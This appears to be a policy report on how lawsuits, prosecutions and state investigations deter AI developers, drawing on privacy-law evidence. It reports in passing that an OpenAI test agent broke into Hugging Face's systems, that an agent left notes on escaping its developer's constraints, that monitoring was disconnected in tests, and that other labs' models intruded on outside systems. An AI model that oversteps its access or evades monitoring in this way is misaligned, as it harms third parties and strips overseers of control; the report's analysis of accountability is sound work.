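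Prosecuting a company for what an AI agent does is difficult because of how American law assigns criminal guilt to companies. A company is usually guilty because an employee committed a crime on the job, at least partly to benefit the company, and the law treats the employee's intention as the company's. If an OpenAI employee had stolen the answers to a test from Hugging Face to improve a model's score, prosecutors could have used this rule. But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so prosecutors would have to find a human who had the required state of mind or persuade a court to extend the rule to software.

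Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, so a case would depend heavily on what the developer knew about its models. In their August letter, the 15 state attorneys general claimed that OpenAI already had warnings. Citing press reports, they wrote that an agent had left notes on how agents could escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The letter does not show that senior staff knew this and chose not to check whether the test environment was sealed. If they did, the case would look quite different from an unforeseeable accident.

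The Justice Department could relax its charging policy, which spells out what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's knowledge, but it cannot change the Act itself. Congress could change the Act, but Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer, told Johnson it was unclear whether that would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

Officials have indicated which cases interest them. An executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The FBI director, Kash Patel, told a Senate hearing in September that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to Tucker. Patel was answering Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley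 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Blanche, who had become attorney general, said the department did not intend to regulate AI but would investigate people in the field who broke the criminal law. As of late September, the FBI had announced no investigation of the incidents.

For an AI lab, Patel's answer is nearly a promise that a careless test will not lead to an FBI investigation, but the lab would be unwise to treat it as permanent. The general time limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors could bring charges over a break-in in July 2026 until July 2031, and a new president takes office in January 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of charges is 1% a year until then and 10% a year afterwards. The total chance over the five years is about 25%, most of it from officials who are not yet in office. This assumes that a court would accept the theory. Executives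 who expect to leave before 2029 may care much less about the later years than the company should.

### What the states have done

State officials have gone a good deal further than federal ones. Their investigations had reached the following stages by early November 2026.

| Authority | Subject | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, criminal | Whether ChatGPT advised a gunman | Inquiry opened in April |
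| Florida, civil | Safety claims, harm to children and other users | Suit filed June 1; back in state court in September; temporary injunction requested September 28 |
| Coalition of 42 states | Treatment of users, including minors | Warning letter in December 2025; subpoena June 12 |
| Group of 15 states | Hugging Face break-in | Letter August 3 |
| Alabama | Hugging Face break-in | Subpoena August 24 |
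| California | Hugging Face break-in and other incidents | Formal investigation, then a subpoena around the end of September |
| Delaware | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Subpoena reported November 2 |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began with a criminal inquiry into allegations that ChatGPT gave advice on choosing weapons to the suspected gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Florida may face the same problem as the federal prosecutors, because helping with a crime is generally an offence only if the helper meant the crime to happen.

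The civil suit avoids most of this problem. Its main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public about how safe and reliable ChatGPT is. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under its deceptive-practices law, the state need only show that a company should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, far above the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53. A general consumer law that long predates ChatGPT may therefore threaten OpenAI more than a statute written for frontier models.

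Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, alleging that he personally approved ChatGPT's features. This puts some of the risk on the person who makes the decisions, which a fine on the company might not do.

Florida and OpenAI have fought over whether a state or federal court will hear the case. Florida disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint but cited the federal law on children's online privacy as a standard. OpenAI used that citation to move the suit to federal court in July (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge sent it back in September, finding no federal jurisdiction over claims under the state's consumer law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

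Uthmeier then went much further, asking for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. A halt to development could cost OpenAI far more than any fine in the complaint. But this is a very ambitious request to make of a single state's court, since OpenAI builds its models elsewhere and sells them worldwide. A company might therefore reasonably consider a full injunction unlikely.

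The 42-state investigation concerns how ChatGPT treats its users. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the subpoena for the coalition. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena covers records on advertising, health data, OpenAI's methods for keeping people engaged, and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The coalition had written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI six months earlier to ask for better safeguards, so it tried persuasion before compulsion, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

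The subpoena arrived about a week after OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Harvey pointed out that a company must disclose an investigation of this size to investors in its prospectus. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". A subpoena before a share sale can cost a company money immediately, even though it does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

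Three weeks after signing the August letter on the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama turned much of it into an order. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains 16 demands. OpenAI must identify everyone involved in the test, describe its safety measures and produce documents on any other unauthorised access by its models. It must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. This last demand could yield the best evidence of what OpenAI knew, which a federal prosecutor would need and does not have.

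Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). This legal theory has a weakness, however, because the direct victim of the break-in was another AI company. Alabama will probably have to connect a failed internal test to consumers, perhaps by showing that OpenAI made false claims to its customers about its safety practices.

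California and Delaware have additional leverage over OpenAI, which is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Both states' attorneys general reviewed its conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. If OpenAI broke one of these commitments, the state might not have to show that anyone was deceived.

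Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California. She promised to sue if necessary and told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'm not shy". A year later Delaware served the company with a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California had served its own a month earlier, as part of a formal investigation into "incidents", in the plural, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

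### Many enforcers, and what they choose to pursue

If only one office enforces a law, a single lenient official can remove the threat, but if many offices enforce it, the threat remains unless nearly all of them are lenient. If 42 attorneys general each had a 5% chance of acting against a company, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%. The company would have to worry about the most aggressive office, even if the others were lenient.

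Attorneys general are only partly independent of one another, because they share evidence, copy each other's legal theories and join coalitions. If the same 42 acted as three blocs, each with a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would fall to about 14%. The real chance is probably somewhere between that figure and the one for 42 independent offices, since Alabama and Florida both signed a joint letter and also pursued OpenAI separately. Members of a coalition can share the cost of a large case, and each state can seek penalties for harm to its own residents. Having several enforcers also makes it less likely that a change of government will end the threat, especially when they come from both parties. All 15 signatories of the August letter were Republicans, while Bonta, James and Jennings are Democrats.

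Even when at least one state is likely to investigate a company, the states may all be unlikely to win in court. If a dozen investigations rest on the same weak legal theory, they could all fail once an appeal court rejects that theory and the other courts are persuaded. Until then, the company has to pay lawyers in each state and answer overlapping demands for documents, whether or not its testing was careless. Federal pre-emption of state law would remove much of this burden along with the threat of state enforcement.

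Critics often say that state attorneys general choose cases for the headlines. Voters elect most of them, and many hope for higher office. Among those who signed the August letter, Ken Paxton of Texas and Steve Marshall of Alabama had entered US Senate races, and Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma were running for governor. Uthmeier announced Florida's suit with the message "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids." An official who wants attention may prefer a case with a famous defendant and a shocking story to one about a dull breach that puts more people at risk.

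A prosecutor's ambition doesn't make a case wrong, and publicity adds to the penalty for misconduct even when a fine is small. But companies learn from the pattern of cases, and they would learn little about safety if prosecutors chose targets for their fame. Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, yet the Alabama, California and Delaware subpoenas went to OpenAI. There are good reasons for this, since OpenAI's incident was the first to become public, the intrusion lasted for days, and the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. But a rival developer can't tell from a subpoena whether the states singled out OpenAI for its poor monitoring or because ChatGPT is famous.

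## How decided cases and settlements change other companies' behaviour

Other companies can learn more from a finished case than from a subpoena. A ruling settles, at least in one court, whether the law covers conduct like theirs, and a penalty or settlement shows how much that conduct can cost. Even a new lawsuit shows that somebody is prepared to sue, long before the outcome is known.

General deterrence is the effect that punishing one company has on how others behave. In the expected-penalty formula, a lawsuit or ruling changes p, the chance of a sanction, and a payment changes the size of the penalty other companies expect. A case can also lower both if other companies see the regulator lose or give up.

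### Do companies notice when others are punished?

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested whether news of penalties reaches other companies. They picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000. One was a 12-month jail sentence for an executive of a Denver electroplating company who had let metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. They telephoned the people in charge of environmental compliance at other sites in the same industry and state as a penalised company. Officials at 233 sites took part, a response rate of 80%. About 70% of the sites had fewer than 100 employees.

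| Respondents who... | Share |
|---|---|
| Recognised the chosen case from a description | 42% |
| Remembered a fine against any other company | 89% |
| Remembered a prison sentence | 31% |
| Had ever acted after hearing of a penalty | 63% |
| Had reviewed their environmental programme | 57% |
| Had installed new equipment | 32% |

The last three rows cover responses to any penalty at any time. The researchers estimated that only 10% to 20% of the sites had responded to the case chosen for their industry.

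Fear of a similar penalty doesn't seem to explain most of these responses. Respondents who thought officials would probably catch and fine an offender were no more likely to have acted than the rest. Most of those who guessed the fine in the chosen case put it far too low. But respondents who could describe a particular case were more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggested that most of these companies already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty prompted them to check whether they did. It also reassured them that rivals who broke the rules were being punished.

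The survey can't establish this, because it compared what people believed on the day of the call with what their companies had done at any time in the past. Respondents also rated the risk to an imaginary offender, and a manager can rate that risk as high without feeling personally at risk.

The survey seems to conflict with Shimshack and Ward's finding that one more fine cut violations across a state's paper mills by about two-thirds, and with a literature review for the EPA that found substantial general deterrence. But fines can reduce violations by serving as reminders as well as threats. The mills were also large plants in regular contact with their regulator, unlike many of the companies in the survey. In *Motivating Management* (2004), a companion study based on interviews, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan found that managers responded much more to years of steady inspection and enforcement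 than to single cases.

AI developers have not been through years of enforcement. Thornton and colleagues thought that single cases might matter more when enforcement is new, so their survey may understate the effect on AI companies. AI developers are also more likely to hear about cases. Only ten of the 40 EPA penalty announcements that the researchers checked got wide coverage, whereas a frontier developer would be very unlikely to miss a big case against a rival.

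### What a settlement leaves open

Most cases against companies end in a settlement, which gives other companies less guidance on the law than a judgment would. No court rules on what the law requires, the company usually admits nothing, and the terms bind only that company. A rival may conclude that the law covers its own conduct too, or merely that the defendant wanted to avoid a trial.

Companies may follow settlements that don't bind them. The FTC has policed companies' privacy promises since the late 1990s, and nearly all of these cases have ended in consent orders, which are settlements between the agency and a single company. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that other companies still look to these orders for guidance, much as they would to case law.

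Critics replied that this is a poor way to make law. Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014) that the case-by-case method had failed in competition law and that the agency should publish guidelines. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) objected that orders against some companies don't give the rest fair notice of what the law forbids. Its objection concerned a credit union's suit accusing the retailer Eddie Bauer of unfair conduct for lacking security measures the FTC had required of other companies. A federal court let the suit proceed.

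Both sides can be right, since the Foundation was concerned with what a court may fairly hold against a company, and Solove and Hartzog with what companies do. A company's lawyer reads a consent order to predict what the agency will pursue next. That prediction may fail when the agency's leadership changes, as it did when the FTC set aside its Rytr order after a year.

Outsiders usually learn less from a private settlement than from an FTC order, because the FTC publishes its orders along with a complaint that explains its legal theory, while private parties can keep their terms secret.

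### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Garcia alleged that Setzer had become addicted to the company's app, Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had first developed the technology.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that Conway treated the app as a product, so its maker could be liable for design defects but not for the ideas the app expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character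 AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worried that any developer might then be liable for harm done by another company's app that uses its model.

The ruling is a weak precedent because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and because other courts don't have to follow a trial court. The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free-speech group FIRE. They settled in January 2026, before any higher court had reviewed the ruling. Goldman pointed out that an Illinois court had recently thrown out similar claims about the game platform Roblox, partly on free speech grounds.

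Goldman still expected plaintiffs' lawyers to take the ruling as a signal to sue. More families did sue AI companies, though some had filed before Conway ruled. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, but ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Other developers could see that Google and Character.AI preferred settling to going to trial, but not what the settlements had cost them.

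Character.AI changed its product substantially while the case was running. It announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and later built a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so the next month. The ban was a real safety investment, because the company gave up a whole group of customers for its main product.

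The ban came five months after Conway's ruling and before the settlement was announced. The ruling may have contributed, but that autumn more families also sued, the FTC demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors.

OpenAI was not a party to the case, but it introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. That lawsuit, rather than general deterrence, may explain the change. A better test would be a chatbot company that changed its product after the ruling without facing a lawsuit or inquiry of its own, but few large ones fitted that description by then.

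### The authors' $1.5 billion

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training an AI model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

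Other developers could see how much Anthropic paid, because a court has to approve a class-action settlement. The amount was very large for a copyright case, but it was only about 2% of the roughly $72 billion that Anthropic could in theory have owed at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. In the same week, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. A rival could take the settlement as a warning, or as a sign that a company that can raise enough money can afford even piracy on this scale.

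AI companies have signed more licences since Anthropic's settlement. In late 2025, for example, Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno, in deals that included licences. But Udio and Suno were settling lawsuits of their own, and publishers had been selling licences well before Anthropic paid. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors half of a $5,000 fee for each book that an AI company could train on.

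Alsup also found it lawful to buy one printed copy of a book and scan it, as Anthropic had done with millions of books. This gave developers a cheaper option than a licence. A developer that wanted to avoid a bill like Anthropic's therefore had a strong reason to stop using pirate sites but a much weaker one to pay authors for permission. If the case did lead to more licensing, it was probably because other judges might disagree with Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in a case against Meta that training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, though he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him.

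The effect on litigation is easier to see. Some authors left the settlement to sue on their own, and many of them sued other companies too. One group, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued six AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. In March 2026 the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books brought a similar suit that also named Apple and Nvidia, Bloomberg Law reported. In June more than 100 authors sued Anthropic over nearly 500 works, asking for up to $150,000 for each, according to Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*. The maximum award would be about $75 million, or 50 times as much per work as the settlement paid.

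These suits may fail. Anthropic has argued that some of the authors who left the settlement missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. But the suits show that a company can still face claims after paying one group of plaintiffs, and that a settlement with one developer can be followed by claims against its rivals.

### Two cases that security officers watched

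News of a case can also spread through a profession. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

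An appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025, so its ruling carries more weight as a precedent than a trial judge's would. The court rejected the argument that Uber had made the hack lawful by authorising it afterwards.

The jury convicted Sullivan of a cover-up, not of running poor security, so the lesson for other security officers was fairly narrow, but many seem to have taken it more broadly. In a 2024 survey by the security vendor BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues facing personal liability had given them a worse opinion of the job. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show that anyone reported breaches sooner. In the same year, the insurer Crum & Forster began selling liability cover for security chiefs. Such cover reduces what they could lose in a lawsuit but can't protect them from prison.

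In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). An employee of either company who hid a relevant incident from the agency would run much the same risk as Sullivan did.

Security officers could draw a more comforting lesson from the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Russian spies had hidden malicious code in the company's network software, which let them into government agencies and businesses. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security. Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case in July 2024, including the claim that weak cybersecurity broke the law on internal accounting controls. He let the SEC pursue its claim that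 a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case.

Defendants can cite Engelmayer's ruling on accounting controls against any later attempt to revive the theory, even after the officials who lost on it have left. They cannot rely on the decision to drop the case in the same way, because the SEC said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. A future SEC could bring a similar fraud claim against another company, citing the part of the ruling in its favour. An AI developer that publishes a misleading account of its safety testing while selling shares to the public could still face such a claim.

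It is hard to tell whether companies became less careful about what they told investors. Since late 2023 an SEC rule has required listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that rule stayed in place when the SolarWinds case ended.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*,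 2026).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or that break some other law. Bot Mutiny listed five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
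- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community. Much of the evidence in their complaint comes from the companies themselves. For example, it quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

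A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument became possible in 2023, when the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the ground that the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies.

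Getting the injunction will be much harder. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the complaint's evidence that advanced AI is hard to control as persuasive, but says this doesn't prove a court has the power to suspend a whole field of technology. The request also goes well beyond the documented harm. A judge who found that OpenAI's tests had led to unlawful hacking could order the company to seal its test environments without stopping it from building better models.

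The law doesn't provide for damages in a private suit, so the injunction is most of the threat. Suppose a court-ordered freeze would cost a company $20 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening. The expected cost is $100 million, enough for a board to take seriously. But a threat improves safety only if safer conduct reduces the threat. Better containment would help a developer answer the claims about hacking and escape, but it would help less against the claim that developing AI of human-level intelligence is itself unlawful.

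All of the companies except Meta also face the September antitrust suit over their alleged agreement to slow down. A company could reduce both risks by slowing down on its own, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

If one of the companies does slow down, the suit may get undeserved credit. Something similar happened after Florida requested its injunction against OpenAI on September 28. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from September 20, before Florida's request, and says it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

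A day after the nonprofits sued, none of the companies had filed a response and no judge had ruled. The court will probably have to decide early on whether the nonprofits' diverted resources count as an injury. If it decides that they do, many other groups that spend money responding to AI risks could try to sue on the same basis, even if these four nonprofits never get their injunction.

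## Evidence from privacy and data security

Technology companies have been subject to privacy and security laws for more than twenty years, which gives a longer record of how they respond to enforcement than the new AI laws do. The record is hard to interpret because laws, lawsuits and scandals often occurred at the same time. It is most useful where the legal duty stayed the same or nearly the same and only enforcement differed.

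### Two states with similar laws and different enforcers

In 2008 Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Texas has a similar law. Most accounts date it to 2009, though Perkins Coie's *Rip Van Wrinkle* traces it to 2001.

Illinois lets people sue a company that mishandles their data. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, according to Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Texas allows up to $25,000 per violation, so a company that compared only the penalties would have worried more about Texas, but there only the attorney general can sue.

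The table combines counts from *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley, 2026) and Legal Newsline. Both sets of counts come from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in such cases.

| Year | Lawsuits in Illinois | Action by Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About two a year | None |
| 2017 | 57 | None |
| 2019 | 321 | None |
| 2022 | 362 | First suit, against Meta, then one against Google |
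| 2023 | 417 | Both cases continued |
| 2024 | 427 | Meta settled |
| 2025 | 150 | Google settled |

The right to sue did not create much of a threat by itself, since hardly anyone used it for almost a decade. Filings began to climb in 2017 and rose sharply after January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm. That ruling removed a core defence, according to a lawyer quoted in Privacy Daily's *After Illinois BIPA Amendment, Confusion Lingers Until Higher Courts Rule* (2025).

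In February 2023 the same court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year could claim at least $500,000 for that year. White Castle, the hamburger chain that lost the case, estimated it might owe its employees more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, which cut that worker's claim to as little as $1,000. Filings fell by about 65% the next year.

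Maatman and Riley think plaintiffs' lawyers moved on to more lucrative privacy statutes. A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *BIPA Litigation May Subside but Don’t Sleep on Compliance* (2025) expected filings to fall because more companies were complying. Both may have happened, but filings dropped so soon after damages were cut that the smaller payouts are the likelier explanation for most of the decline. Private enforcement can therefore decline as quickly as enforcement by an agency.

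Facebook eventually paid under both states' laws. A judge approved a $650 million settlement with Illinois users in 2021 (ABC News, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*). Texas brought its first case under its law in 2022, against the same company, by then renamed Meta, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 (Hunton, *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for Record $1.4 Billion*). Meta is paying that settlement over five years (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Google settled with Texas for about $1.375 billion in 2025, though that deal also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

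Meta paid roughly $50 per resident of Illinois and $45 per resident of Texas. The type of enforcer seems to have made little difference to how much Meta paid per resident, but a large difference to when it paid. Users in Illinois first sued in 2015, seven years before the state of Texas did.

### What the companies built, and where they offered it

If enforcement drove companies' conduct, we would expect them to have been more careful in Illinois than in Texas until about 2022. Their products only partly fit that pattern.

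| Feature using face recognition | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's suggestions of whom to tag in photos, 2011–2021 | Offered | Offered |
| Google's Nest home cameras, by 2018 | Withheld | No reported block |
| Google's art-selfie tool, 2018 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Meta's test against scam ads, 2024 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Amazon's Ring doorbells, 2025 | Withheld | Withheld |

Google's art-selfie tool, which matched users' faces to paintings, is some evidence against the claim that companies ignore unenforced laws. Google blocked the tool in Texas four years before the state first sued anyone under its biometric law. It left the tool available in Washington, where the attorney general also enforces a biometric law, but Proskauer's *Google App Disables Art-Selfie Biometric Comparison Tool in Illinois and Texas* (2018) pointed out that Washington's law was less demanding. Google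 seems to have responded to the statutes' requirements, even where nobody had enforced them.

The block has other possible explanations. Google was already defending a lawsuit in Illinois over its photo service, and extending a block from one state to another would have taken engineers little work. The Texas attorney general could also have sued at any time. Google confirmed the block but would not give a reason, according to Identity Week's *Google blocks face match in states with biometric laws*. A lawyer whose firm was suing Facebook thought Google was being "overly cautious" (Gizmodo's *The Very Good Reason Why You Can't Get That Google Art*). Proskauer wondered whether Google was hinting to legislators that strict laws would deprive their residents of new features.

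Facebook took much more risk. It kept suggesting tags in both states for years after its Illinois users sued. In November 2021, nine months after the Illinois settlement won approval and three months before Texas sued, it announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete more than a billion face templates. The worldwide shutdown is weak evidence about either state's enforcement, because Facebook was also under a federal order that restricted its use of face recognition, and civil-rights groups had been attacking the technology. The company itself cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) reported.

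Since Texas began suing, companies seem to treat it and Illinois alike. Meta resumed using face recognition in 2024 to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces, but excluded both states, along with Britain and the European Union (RNZ). Amazon told reporters that Ring's feature for recognising visitors would not be available in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. When EFF (2025) asked about Washington and roughly 16 other states that require consent for sensitive data, Amazon replied that it expects customers to obey the law and shows them a reminder in the app.

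The comparison between Illinois and Texas is good evidence that who can sue, and for how much, determines how many cases a law produces, but only moderate evidence about companies' conduct. The two statutes differ, the product list is short, and companies that design for a national market may extend their caution about Illinois to Texas. Many of the Illinois suits also concerned employers' fingerprint clocks, and nobody has measured those employers' responses with the same care.

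### One European law, many regulators

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied the same rules on personal data in every member state. National regulators do most of the enforcement and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These regulators differ in budget, staff and willingness to confront companies, so researchers can study how companies with the same legal duties behave under different enforcement.

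Germany offers a useful comparison because its states have their own data-protection authorities, with different budgets. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, examined the privacy policies of a large sample of German companies. The GDPR requires these policies to contain certain information, which is easy to check, and to be readable, which is a matter of judgement. Companies added the required information whatever their regulator's budget. Their policies did not become more readable on average, but they did better on readability where the authority had more money.

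This is some of the best available evidence on enforcement capacity, because the law was the same throughout. States with well-funded regulators may differ in other ways, and a readable policy doesn't protect data. Still, the result suggests that a regulator's budget matters most for duties that outsiders can't easily check, such as AI safety testing.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies they used for services such as advertising and analytics, many of which collect visitors' data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the reduction had disappeared, although the law had not changed.

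One explanation is that website owners had expected fines and relaxed when few came. Another is that they used fewer trackers while setting up consent banners, then lawfully brought the trackers back. The study can't fully separate these explanations, so it is moderate evidence that the fear of enforcement wore off.

A French case shows the effect of enforcement more clearly, at least for one company. In January 2022 France's data-protection regulator fined Google €150 million because users could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The regulator acted under France's cookie rules, which are separate from the GDPR's system of fines. It gave Google three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. In April Google introduced a "reject all" button, first in France, and said it would extend it to the rest of Europe. It is hard to see what else would have prompted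 the change in France at that time. The daily penalty was trivial for Google, so the regulator's precise demand and the prospect of further fines probably mattered more.

Most European enforcement has been slower and less precise. Filippo Lancieri's *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (2022) reviewed more than two dozen studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law, and found a wide gap between the protections in the law and what companies did. Lancieri blamed two problems that weaken markets, lawsuits and regulators as checks on companies. Companies know far more about their use of data than outsiders do, and the largest have enough market power that unhappy users have few alternatives.

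In a 2024 survey by the privacy group noyb of more than 1,000 people who work on compliance, about 74% said that a regulator who inspected an average company would find significant violations. About two-thirds thought a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and around six in ten thought fines on other companies would do so too. noyb brings complaints against companies and wants more enforcement, so its respondents may not be typical. Their predictions of what managers would do are also weaker evidence than records of what managers did.

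By January 2026 European regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under the GDPR, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Meta alone made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024. By the privacy group noyb's count, only 1.3% of the cases before EU regulators between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The Irish regulator imposed more than half of the €7.1 billion, because it leads cases against the many American technology companies that have their European headquarters in Ireland. Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, so a company that appeals can delay payment for years.

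Neither the total nor the 1.3% shows how likely a company is to be fined for a particular breach, because many complaints are trivial and regulators settle others by getting the company to change something. But the figures help explain why so many compliance staff expect violations even though the law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover.

### Did breach-notification laws make companies invest?

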